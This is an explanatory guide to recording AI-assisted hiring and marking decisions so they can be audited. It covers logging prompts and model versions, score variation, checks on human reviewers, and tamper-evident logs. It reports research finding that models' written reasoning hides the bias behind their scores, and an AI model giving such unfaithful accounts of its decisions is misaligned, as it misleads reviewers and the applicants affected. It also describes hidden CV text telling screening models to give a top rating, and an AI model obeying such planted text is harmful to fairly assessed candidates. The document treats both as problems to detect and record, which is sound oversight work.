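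Solozobov proposes storing hashes of personal data by default instead of the data itself. A hash can prove that a PDF produced in court is the one the tool received, provided that someone still has the PDF. Hashing is a poor choice for the extracted facts, because anyone can hash every number from 0 to 50 and see which one matches the applicant's years of experience. The deployer can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the calculation. But an applicant who asks for her data would still receive a string of characters instead of "2 years", the fact she most needs.

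Splitting the record across separate stores protects people better without losing any information. The deployer can keep the CVs and letters in one store and the scores, versions and times in another, linked only by the decision number. An analyst comparing selection rates then never needs to open a CV. Data on sex or ethnicity, where the law allows the deployer to collect it, can go in a third store that fewer people can read.

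Exam video is the hard case because a recording may show a candidate's bedroom and family. One compromise is to keep the flagged clip, with a few minutes either side, and delete the rest after the appeal period. The exam board can then no longer check whether the tool ignored the same behaviour in other candidates, a comparison that someone alleging discrimination would want. That loss is probably acceptable because the recordings are so intrusive. A line of text showing how many years of experience a tool counted is much less intrusive, so the same argument does not justify deleting it.

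## Recording evaluations made by language models

The version number and settings of conventional scoring software almost completely determine how it treats a given CV. But a language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also receives a written instruction, called a *prompt*, with the CV or essay. The model writes an answer, and other software extracts a score from that answer. The deployer can therefore change how the tool marks by rewording the prompt, without changing the model's version number. The same model can also return different scores for the same request.

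### What the prompt can change

For *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. They first tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments. The prompts differed in how much of the marking rubric they contained, whether they gave the usual spread of grades, and whether they told the model to work through the criteria one by one. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks out of 100 depending only on the prompt, while GPT's ranged from 8.8 to 9.5. Including the university's full rubric made Gemini's marks 1.26 points less accurate on average.

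A record that says only "Gemini 3 Flash" therefore leaves out something that could move a student by a third of a degree class. The decision record needs these fields in addition to the general list:

| Field | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Prompt as sent | The complete text, including the rubric and the candidate's own words |
| Added material | Example essays, grade distributions and retrieved documents, in the order sent |
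| Model snapshot | The provider and the dated version, with any identifier the provider returns for its own setup |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, level of reasoning and length limit, including those left at the default |
| Raw output | The whole response, before any software takes a score from it |
| Extraction and combination | The rule that turned the response, or several responses, into one score |
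| Attempts | Every call to the model, with its time, result or error, and whether it counted |

A deployer can store a rubric once in the system record and refer to it in decision records, but should keep its own copy of the wording. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its service for storing reusable prompts. A decision record that held only the identifier of a prompt stored there may no longer lead to the prompt's text. Keeping the assembled prompt also reveals mistakes in the assembly, such as a rubric for the wrong question or an essay cut off halfway. The order of example essays matters too. Earlier experiments that Corsi and colleagues cite found that reordering the same examples could move a model from near its best accuracy to near chance.

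The record should give the model's dated name, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which identifies a particular snapshot. A provider can point a general name such as "gpt-5" at a newer snapshot. Providers also change the software around a model. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that OpenAI returns a code called `system_fingerprint` to help customers track such changes, so the deployer should store that code with each response.

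An audit trail needs the model's raw output because the software that reads it can fail. If a model writes "Strong on 3 of the 4 criteria. Mark: 4" and the software takes the first number it finds, the file would record 3 as the model's mark.

Failed calls belong in the log for a similar reason. For one assignment in the UK study, one of the three models returned an error instead of a mark. The other two returned marks about 50 points below the human one, which the researchers attributed to a processing failure. A university using either of those two would have received a failing mark that looked valid, with no error message.

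### Hidden text and the original file

A CV may contain text that a language model reads but a recruiter cannot see. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 196,682 CVs held by the recruitment software company hireEZ and found that about 1% contained invisible text apparently meant to influence screening. In more than 90% of those cases, the hidden text was only professional content, such as extra skills. The rest contained instructions to the software, for example to give the candidate a top rating.

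An employer needs to keep the original file beside the extracted text to show that a résumé listed skills in invisible text. In the extracted text alone, the hidden skills look like any others, and nobody can tell from a picture of the page alone why the score was so high.

Keeping the original file also protects applicants from false accusations. Zhang and colleagues used two detectors, manually reviewed 100 CVs that only the first had flagged, and cleared 40 of them. The causes of these false flags included decorative text in the background colour and watermark fragments left by document converters. An applicant needs the original file to show that her template was responsible. The record should also include the flagged words, the detector's version, the name of whoever judged the text deliberate, and the scores with and without that text. The same applies to essays that students submit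 as typed files.

### Why identical requests get different scores

Some variation in a language model's answers is deliberate. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The *temperature* setting controls how often it draws less probable tokens. At zero it always takes the most probable token, so identical requests ought to produce identical answers, though on hosted services they often don't.

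The explanation is that computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds it to 1,230. Adding another 4 again leaves 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

To save time, the provider's server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can slightly change the results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one comes first. The rest of the answer follows from that token, so a student's mark can depend on how busy the server was.

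For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were the same.

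Like batching, caching can make a model give different answers to the same request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ruled out batching by sending requests one at a time, and traced differences to caching, where a server reuses calculations from an earlier request. With the cache off, the answers repeated exactly.

A deployer using a hosted model cannot see the batch or the cache, so it cannot log them. It may also be unable to set the temperature to zero. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, found that the OpenAI models they tested accept only the default temperature when their reasoning mode is on. The deployer can still measure how much its own tool's output varies and keep the results in the system record.

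*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across different chips, batch sizes and models. Numerical variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding will therefore rarely change an essay's mark when a model gives a 4 a probability near 1, but it may change the mark when the probability is split between 3 and 4.

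### How much scores vary in practice

Ul Haq and colleagues had language models score 572 CVs seven times each, with the same instructions and the same seven-part rubric. GPT-6 Luna's verdict of "fit" or "not fit" differed from its usual verdict on the same CV 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The shortlists were much less stable. The researchers took the five CVs with the highest average score in each pool of 41 to 65 and checked how many were missing from the top five in a single run. For Luna, 29.6% were missing, or between one and two out of five, and for Sol, 18.3%. This was partly because many candidates tied at the cut-off. An employer that shortlists this way should record the ties and the rule for breaking them.

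Essay marks were steadier in the UK study. Corsi and colleagues marked 165 assignments five times with each model at temperature zero. The degree class stayed the same across all five runs for 99.4% of assignments with Gemini, 98.2% with Claude and 86.7% with GPT.

*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports four runs over 435 handwritten exam scripts. All four runs agreed on 97.07% of the criterion scores, split three to one on 2.09% and split evenly on 0.84%. Each script had 28 criteria, so the runs disagreed on an average of about 0.8 criteria per script. Whether this affects the grade depends on how near the script is to a grade boundary.

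Consistency figures for language models don't transfer from one task to another. When *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models judge chatbot answers, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. A deployer has to test consistency with its own model, prompt and type of document.

### An essay on the pass mark

Suppose a tool marks essays from 1 to 6 and the pass mark is 4. Ten runs on the same essay give a 4 seven times and a 3 three times. If 30% is the true chance of a 3 on any run, a university that runs the tool once has a 30% chance of failing this student.

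It could instead run the tool three times and take the majority. The student then fails if two or three of the runs return a 3:

- exactly two 3s: 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189
- three 3s: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

She still fails 21.6% of the time, and about 16.3% of the time with five runs. Voting lowers the failure rate slowly when a case is this close.

It is better to send the essay to an examiner whenever the three runs disagree, which happens 63% of the time for this essay. In another 34.3% of cases, all three runs return a 4 and she passes. In the remaining 2.7%, all three return a 3 and she fails without a person looking at the essay, down from 21.6%. Small splits are common across 28 criteria, so it makes sense to involve an examiner only if the split could change the grade.

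The 30% figure is uncertain, because a score of 3 in three of ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A university that wants to know how its tool behaves near the boundary should test many borderline essays rather than running one essay ten times.

The decision record should include every run, in order, with its raw output. The system record should state how many runs the tool makes and how it combines them, and someone should approve that rule before marking starts. Otherwise a clerk could rerun failing essays for some students and keep the better score. One such rerun would cut this student's chance of failing to 9%, and a log containing only the final mark would not show the rerun.

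Marking every essay more than once would add almost nothing with a tool as consistent as Gemini was in the UK study. A test before marking starts will show whether the repeats are worth paying for.

### How accurate the scores are

Running a language model several times on the same essay shows which mark it usually gives, but that mark may be wrong. If examiners would have given the essay a failing 3 and the model usually passes it, taking the majority vote makes an undeserved pass more likely than a single run would.

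The marks in the UK study were consistent but often inaccurate. Corsi and colleagues measured agreement with human markers by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large disagreements more heavily. The best results were 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. All three models bunched their marks towards the middle. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models put them about 2.5 to 3 points apart. On average, the models marked first-class work nearly 12 points too low.

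Combining models did not reliably help, because all three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments. Human markers are an imperfect standard too, with correlations between two markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93 in the studies the researchers cite. The best model at Cambridge fell within that range, but the models at the other two universities were near the bottom of it or below.

Other settings give different results. *iRULER* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 on 640 short essays by learners of English, after averaging five runs per essay. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compares two trained human raters with seven AI raters on an American school exam in Chinese. The humans were more reliable overall, but combining human and AI scores improved reliability.

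Testing a model that screens CVs is difficult because it requires knowing which candidate is better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing pairs of CVs for 186 real job descriptions, in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and some more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs, and many other models scored below 95%. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often chose one anyway instead of abstaining. A tool forced to rank candidates will rank equally qualified ones too, so the employer's log should note when the candidates' qualifications gave no reason to rank one above the other.

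Newer models may well do better on all these tests. But no single prompt or model in the UK study was best at every university, so an accuracy figure from a vendor's other customers is weak evidence of how accurate the tool will be for this deployer. The system record should include the results of a test on the deployer's own scripts or vacancies, run with the same model snapshot and prompt as the live tool.

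### Replay, reconstruction and withdrawn models

If a replay of conventional software returns a different score, the version, settings or input probably differ from the record. With a hosted language model, the difference may be ordinary variation. A matching score also proves little. The student who got a 3 would get another 3 on 30% of replays, and a match would not show that the essay deserved a 3.

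*Reconstruction* means using stored records to establish what the deployer sent to the model, what the model returned and how the software turned that output into a decision, without running the model again. It requires only complete records, so a deployer can still do it after the model is no longer available. Replaying an input can also show how the model usually treats it, provided that someone replays it many times and reports the spread of scores.

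Ojewale and colleagues point out that audit trails show the order of events but not whether one event caused another, so reconstructing an evaluation doesn't establish what caused its result. An explanation such as "with five years of experience, your score would have been 79" requires running the language model several times with the original figure and several times with the altered one, because part of the difference between two single runs could be chance.

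All such tests require a model that still exists. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December. An employer that used the model to reject someone in November 2026 has a few weeks to run it again, but California requires the employer to keep the records for four years. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. Customised versions become unavailable when the model they came from is shut down. The Houston court relied on a case in which the urine samples no longer existed for a second test, and a person evaluated by a withdrawn model is in a similar position.

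When a provider retires a model, the successor it recommends is a different evaluator. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models judged the same CVs, and their final judgements differed on 39% of them. A deployer can rescore an old application with the successor, but it should label the result as a new evaluation, not a replay.

When a provider announces a withdrawal, the deployer should do the following before the shutdown date:

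- Run the old model repeatedly on every open appeal and on recent borderline cases, and store all the outputs.
- Run the old and new models on the same sample and keep the comparison.
- Give the new model its own deployment identifier and have someone approve it.
- Ask whether the provider will sell continued access. OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity after shutdown.

Where exact replay is essential, the deployer can run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. It must then keep both the model files and the software that runs them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for running models, that is designed to return identical outputs every time. In a small test by Thinking Machines Lab, a batch of requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with an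 improved method for making outputs repeatable. Most exam boards and employers could tolerate that delay, but a small school doesn't have the staff and equipment to run a model in-house.

### Reasons written by the model

A language model can explain its score in writing, but the explanation is not a reliable record of the reason for the decision. An explanation written after the score can't have influenced it, and one written before the score does influence it but may leave out what mattered most.

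Experiments on hiring have found that models' written reasoning can omit biases that affect their decisions. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that when models treat CVs differently according to the ethnicity or gender a name suggests, their written reasoning virtually never mentions it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) used realistic hiring prompts that led models to make biased decisions, and monitoring the written reasoning did not detect the bias.

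Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested how language models judge pairs of summaries. They kept the texts fixed and changed only the labels the model saw, for example by marking a summary as a language model's work when older software had produced it. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the labels. The shift was smaller when the model had to write down its evidence, with quotations from the source, before scoring. The tests used summaries, so the size of the effect on essays is unknown.

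*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side, finding that the better models' reasons for essay scores closely resembled those of human raters. A reason that resembles a human rater's may still not be what produced the score, though it could be useful feedback for the student.

Asking a model to explain its evaluation can also change the result. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on 4,100 CVs, with and without a request for an explanation, and found that the request may amplify bias. The request is therefore part of the evaluation tool, and an employer that adds it halfway through filling a vacancy has changed that tool.

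The explanation a model generates with its score is worth keeping because it can contain checkable facts. If the model misread a CV, a sentence such as "the candidate has only two years of relevant experience" would point an appeal reviewer to the error. The explanation should have its own field, separate from the reasons a person gave and from the results of any test with altered input. A suitable label is "Generated by the model with the score. Nobody has verified that these reasons determined it." The deployer should not copy the explanation into a rejection letter as its own reasons unless someone has checked them against the application.

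## Recording what the human reviewer did

Many organisations tell candidates that a person made the final decision. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft offered schools a model sentence for scholarship letters: "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The rejected shift manager could have received much the same sentence, although the recruiter confirmed 46 rejections together without opening her CV. In the comment Contestability published on the rules, Thornhill also asked for records, made at the time of the decision, of what the human decision-maker considered.

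### What to log about the first reviewer

| Field | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | A staff code, her role, and her training on this tool |
| Authority | Whether she could change the result alone or needed someone's approval |
| Screen | What the page displayed (score, threshold, red markers, the model's explanation) and which documents she opened |
| Order | Her own provisional view, if she recorded one, and whether she had already seen the score |
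| Time | When she opened the case and when she decided; how many cases she confirmed together |
| Decision | Confirmed, changed, passed to someone else, or no view |
| Reason | Her own words, written with the decision and stored apart from any explanation the tool produced |

The deployer can store each version of the page layout once, in the system record, and log only what the reviewer opened, since a screenshot of every case would copy a lot of personal data. The system record should also include whatever the deployer told reviewers about the tool's accuracy, since this may affect how carefully they check.

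An audit log needs a definition for each reviewer action it records. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, a candidate counts as "viewed" when their short summary appears in a recruiter's search results. Recruiters can contact candidates without opening the full CV, so an appeal reviewer would be wrong to take "viewed" to mean that the recruiter read the CV.

A yes-or-no field for "override" is also too crude. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording work that people and AI tools share, has separate fields for the tool's draft, the person's final version and the reason for the change. It distinguishes changes that keep the tool's decision from changes that replace it. An examiner who rewrites the feedback on an essay but leaves the tool's mark of 58 unchanged has not overruled the tool, and counting her edit as an override would make the review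 look stricter than it was.

### How far people follow a tool's advice

In a University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States chose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. They had four minutes per job to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two white and two from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and the fifth was unqualified. Three places can't be split evenly, so any choice of three qualified candidates favoured one group. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the bias in them.

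For the better-paid jobs, participants without advice favoured the white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the tool recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the tool was less biased, the effect was smaller, and participants' choices matched the tool's rates almost exactly. Participants who rated the advice as poor were still swayed by it in some conditions, and hiring experience made no detectable difference.

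Because the candidates were equally qualified, following the tool never meant choosing a worse one. The experiment is good evidence that people pass on a tool's bias when they have little else to base a choice on. It didn't test whether they would notice a plain mistake, and the participants were paid online volunteers, not recruiters.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how 1,339 Greek teachers responded to a plainly wrong mark. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI system had.

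When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.3 points to the error, or 22% of the colleague group's error. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

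Even with the right answers in front of them and no AI involved, teachers left 1.4 points of a three-point error in place, which is more worrying than the 22% figure that has had most of the attention. Most of the problem came from showing teachers a proposed mark, and the AI label added to it. Real marking is harder because there is no list of correct answers, and the researchers say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could increase or reduce reliance on the tool. One of them, Rigissa Megalokonomou, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

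### When reviewers help and when they make things worse

Professional recruiters seem to review CVs less carefully when they believe their tool is good. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to each review 44 CVs for a software engineering job and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, for which he had real test results. He randomly gave recruiters a better tool, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. Those with the better tool spent less time on each CV and were more likely to follow its recommendation automatically. He reports that their assessments were also less accurate than those of recruiters with the weaker tool.

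The economist Jason Collins (2024) disputes the conclusion drawn from this. In *Human-AI collaboration*, he calculates from the working paper that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without a tool, 75.4% with the weaker one and 74.4% with the better one, which he considers about the same. The better tool was right 85% of the time on its own, so recruiters who accepted all its recommendations would have been more accurate than any group in the experiment. Their overrides therefore reduced accuracy overall.

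*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field study of 15 service-sector firms in which Hoffman and colleagues found that higher rates of exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average. The review adds that this does not show that less human discretion is better everywhere.

Collins's argument is strong for a task like Dell'Acqua's, where the recruiters and the tool have the same information and the answer depends on one measurable quality. It is weaker when the reviewer can see something the tool got wrong, as with the misread CVs. Similarly, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

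Reviewers may also correct a tool's bias. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled over 27 months. An AI system offered a list of candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters could use it or go straight to their own search. The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so that 1 means parity:

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
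|---|---|
| The AI's top picks, with no recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, then searched | 0.854 |

Recruiters who checked the list scored highest for gender balance on the candidates they found afterwards (0.876), compared with 0.791 for those they contacted from the list itself. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on how hard the vacancy looked, so differences between vacancies may explain some of the gap. Jobindex, where Kaya works, does not know who was eventually hired, so the study measures gender balance and not whether recruiters chose better people.

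### Four overrides in 1,000 cases

If an employer's log shows that its recruiters overruled the tool in four of 1,000 cases, that could mean the tool made few errors or that the recruiters were not checking its decisions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the oversight of AI in software development, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". Over a long enough period that must be right, but a tool that errs on average once in 1,000 cases would leave even a perfectly attentive reviewer with nothing to correct in about 37% of 1,000-case samples.

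An independent measure of the tool's error rate sometimes shows whether reviewers are applying their own standard. The University of Cambridge reports that the AI systems in the UK marking study matched the human degree class for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. If examiners at these universities used such a tool and changed only four classes in 1,000, they would not be applying the standard they use when they mark alone.

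Most employers have no such figure, but they can plant errors. The employer inserts 50 applications with known mistakes among the real ones and counts how many the recruiters catch. If they catch 12, the catch rate is 24%. A rough estimate of the real errors in the 1,000 cases is then:

real errors ≈ overrides ÷ catch rate = 4 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 17

The recruiters caught 12 of the 50 planted errors, so their four overrides suggest about 17 real errors, of which about 13 went through. If they had caught 48 of the 50, the same four overrides would suggest that the tool was good and had made only about four real errors. The estimate assumes that all four overrides were correct and that the planted errors were as easy to spot as real ones. It also rests on a small sample. Catching 12 of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 14% to 37%, which puts the real errors between 11 and 28, even before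 allowing for chance in the number of overrides.

A recruiter who rejects everything the tool recommends would catch all 50, so the employer also has to count how often reviewers overrule correct results. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends that someone read individual cases alongside the figures.

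The choice of errors matters because some are not visible in the text under review. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 people reviewed AI-produced work containing eight planted defects. Five were visible in the text, but reviewers could find the other three only by checking a claim against its evidence. In a CV tool, "0 months" beside a current job is a visible error. If the extracted history looks sensible but omits one of the applicant's jobs, a reviewer can find the error only by opening the CV. Omissions may be the hardest errors to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers over them. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. Human reviewers might do better, but an employer should not assume so.

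Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers detect mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes this possibility and adds that people are worse at finding rare things. Planting fifty mistakes among 1,000 applications makes mistakes much more common than usual, so it is better to spread them over several months. The paper also gives a rule of thumb for stopping review altogether, which is that the number of cases audited without finding an error should equal three divided by the highest acceptable error rate. An employer that would accept a 1% error rate needs to audit 300 cases without finding an error.

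The planted applications should be invented, so that no real person gets a wrong decision. Once the exercise ends, the log should label them as tests so that they don't distort the selection rates.

### What time on the page can show

Logged review time can show that a recruiter didn't read a CV, for example when a two-page CV was open for only four seconds. A longer time doesn't show that the recruiter read it, since the page may have stayed open for four minutes during a phone call. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study in which programmers wore eye-tracking glasses while checking an AI agent's work, distinguishes between how careful people think they were, what they visibly did to check, and whether they fixed the planted defect. Review time is evidence of visible checking, but someone reviewing an appeal usually wants to know whether the recruiter corrected the system's mistakes.

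Short review times also need careful interpretation, since an experienced recruiter may see in ten seconds that an applicant lacks a compulsory licence. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time per vacancy in busy periods, so a fall in review time there may reflect that instruction. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less time on review when they had the better tool. Collins doubts that their accuracy really fell but finds the effect on time more believable.

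Timing data is more useful if the log also records which documents the reviewer opened, as Dell'Acqua did, along with the length of the queue and the time available. If a recruiter had 200 applications and three hours, she had 54 seconds for each, so the workload alone shows that she could not have read them all properly. The software must also divide the time for bulk actions by the number of cases, or 46 rejections confirmed in two minutes will appear as 46 two-minute reviews.

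### Hiding the score, requiring reasons and adding a second reader

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the system's decision. The experiments support this indirectly. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study chose evenly until they saw biased advice, and Greek teachers stayed close to whatever mark they saw first, though neither study hid a score and then revealed it. However, the Danish recruiters who looked at the AI's list before searching ended up with the more balanced selection, and Dell'Acqua's figures show that a reviewer's first judgement is not necessarily the better one.

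The gain for the audit trail is clearer than the gain in accuracy. With both views on file, the deployer can see how often the tool changed a reviewer's mind and, later, which view was right. In the Houston case, classroom ratings time-stamped before supervisors saw the test-based scores might have settled whether the district pressed supervisors to make the ratings match the scores.

Reading 1,000 CVs without seeing the score takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. An employer may therefore prefer to hide the score for only a random 100, which take a little over three hours to read.

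Requiring reviewers to give reasons has the least evidence behind it. None of the experiments above compared reviewers who had to give reasons with reviewers who did not. Asking for reasons only when a reviewer overrules the tool also makes agreeing the quicker option, so reviewers should give reasons for a sample of confirmations as well.

A second reader makes sense for borderline cases because small errors matter most there. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), AI marks for handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 with human marks but were 0.68 marks higher on average, and the gap persisted when the grading was repeated a week later. The high correlation doesn't rule out such a gap, because adding the same amount to every mark leaves the correlation unchanged. Two-thirds of a mark is trivial for most students, but it changes the grade for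 some near a boundary. Given how the Greek teachers behaved, the second reader should see neither the tool's mark nor the first reader's.

Large errors do not cluster near the threshold, though. Misreading "to date" lowered the shift manager applicant's score by 24 points. The same mistake would have given an applicant who deserved 70 a score of 46, and a second reader who saw only borderline cases would have missed her. The deployer should also send the second reader a random sample of clear rejections.

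### Surveillance and boilerplate

Recording when a recruiter opened each CV, how long she took and how many planted errors she missed is close monitoring of her work. Staff have good reason to object, particularly if they suspect the figures will be used in their appraisals. A reviewer who expects that may also game the log by leaving pages open or occasionally overruling the tool for show.

The effect on reviewers depends largely on what the deployer does with the data. It can tell reviewers beforehand that it plants errors, report the share caught only for whole teams, store staff codes apart from names, and keep the log out of appraisals. It does not need to record keystrokes, webcam images or eye-tracking data. In Germany, the works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff, and employers elsewhere would be wise to negotiate the same points with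 their staff.

Planted errors are a poor way to rank individual reviewers. If ten recruiters split 50 errors evenly, each sees only five. A recruiter who catches 60% of errors in the long run would catch two or fewer of her five about 32% of the time, and would look careless by chance.

The log can also protect the reviewer. When a wrongly rejected applicant complains, an employer may be tempted to blame the reviewer. If the log shows that the reviewer had three hours to check 200 names and was not shown the CVs, the responsibility lies with whoever designed the job.

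Boilerplate reasons are a harder problem. According to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, ceremonial sign-off replaces substantive review when reviewers are overloaded or the output reads fluently. An overloaded recruiter who must give a reason for each rejection will paste "does not meet requirements" 200 times, or have a chatbot write 200 different versions. Asking for one fact from the application helps a little, because an appeal reviewer can check "two years' experience" against the CV, even if the recruiter copied it from the tool. Repeated text is easy to count, and a long run of it suggests that the review was cursory. But a varied, fluent reason is no longer good evidence that a person thought about the case, so a deployer with limited reviewer time should use it for blind readings of a sample of cases before requiring all reviewers to write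 reasons.

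## Protecting the record and deciding how long to keep it

The people with the strongest reason to change a decision record often have access to it. When a rejected applicant's lawyer contacts an employer, the employer can open its own database, and the vendor whose software made the error can open its logs. The EU AI Act's articles on logging don't require tamper resistance, although Solozobov describes the logs under the Act as tamper-resistant. A deployer that wants an inspector or a court to believe its records has to add that protection itself and keep the records until the time for challenges has passed.

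### Detecting a changed entry

SHA-256, the usual hash function, produces a 64-character code whether the input is one line or an hour of video. The same input always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different code, and cryptographers designed the function so that nobody can feasibly construct a second input with the same code.

In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the previous entry's code. Real codes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that would not stop a competent forger. The rule adds the score to the previous code, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits.

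| Entry | Score | Calculation | Code stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | (0 + 64) × 37 = 2,368 | 368 |
| 2 | 71 | (368 + 71) × 37 = 16,243 | 243 |
| 3 | 58 | (243 + 58) × 37 = 11,137 | 137 |

Suppose the threshold was 65 and a clerk rejected the second applicant by mistake. When she complains, he changes her score from 71 to 61. Anyone who recalculates entry 2 now gets (368 + 61) × 37 = 15,873, which gives 873, but the log holds 243, so the check fails. If he also replaces the stored code with 873, entry 2 passes and entry 3 fails, because (873 + 58) × 37 = 34,447 gives 447 and the log holds 137.

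The clerk can then recalculate every code to the end of the log. All the checks will pass, and the only difference will be that the log ends in 447 instead of 137. That difference is noticeable only if someone wrote down 137 before the edit, somewhere the clerk cannot reach.

### Lodging the latest code outside the organisation

The deployer should therefore send the latest code at regular intervals to an outsider with no reason to help it hide a mistake. The code contains nothing readable about any applicant. The vendor is a convenient recipient but not the best one, because both the vendor and the employer may want evidence of a software error to disappear. A works council, trade union, exam regulator or commercial timestamping service has less to gain from hiding errors. If the deployer sends the code only at midnight, a clerk can edit that day's entries in the afternoon without being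 detected. Sending it hourly leaves less time for this and costs almost nothing.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes what an organisation could still do without an outside witness: leave out records it has not yet sealed, show different versions of the log to different people, or go back to an older copy of everything. Beshane's prototype also issues a receipt for each decision, with a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record. An employer could print the receipt at the foot of each rejection letter so that rejected applicants could act as witnesses to their own entries.

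### Proving that one entry belongs to a large log

A chain is slow to check. To show an applicant that a log of a million entries includes hers, the deployer might have to give her a large part of the log, including other people's entries. A *Merkle tree* solves both problems.

In a log of eight entries, the deployer hashes each one, then hashes the eight codes in neighbouring pairs to get four, and repeats the pairing until one code, the *root*, remains. It lodges the root with an outside party. To prove to an applicant that her entry, number 3, is in the log, the deployer gives her three codes: the code of entry 4, the combined code of entries 1 and 2, and the combined code of entries 5 to 8. She hashes her entry, combines the result with each code in turn, and compares the final code with the root. If they match, her entry was in the log when the deployer lodged the root.

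Doubling the number of entries in the log adds one code to the proof. A log of eight entries needs three codes, one of 1,024 needs ten, and one of 1,048,576 needs 20. At 32 bytes per code, a proof for a log of a million entries takes 640 bytes. In Beshane's tests, sealing 100,000 records this way took less than a tenth of a second, and checking one proof took four millionths of a second.

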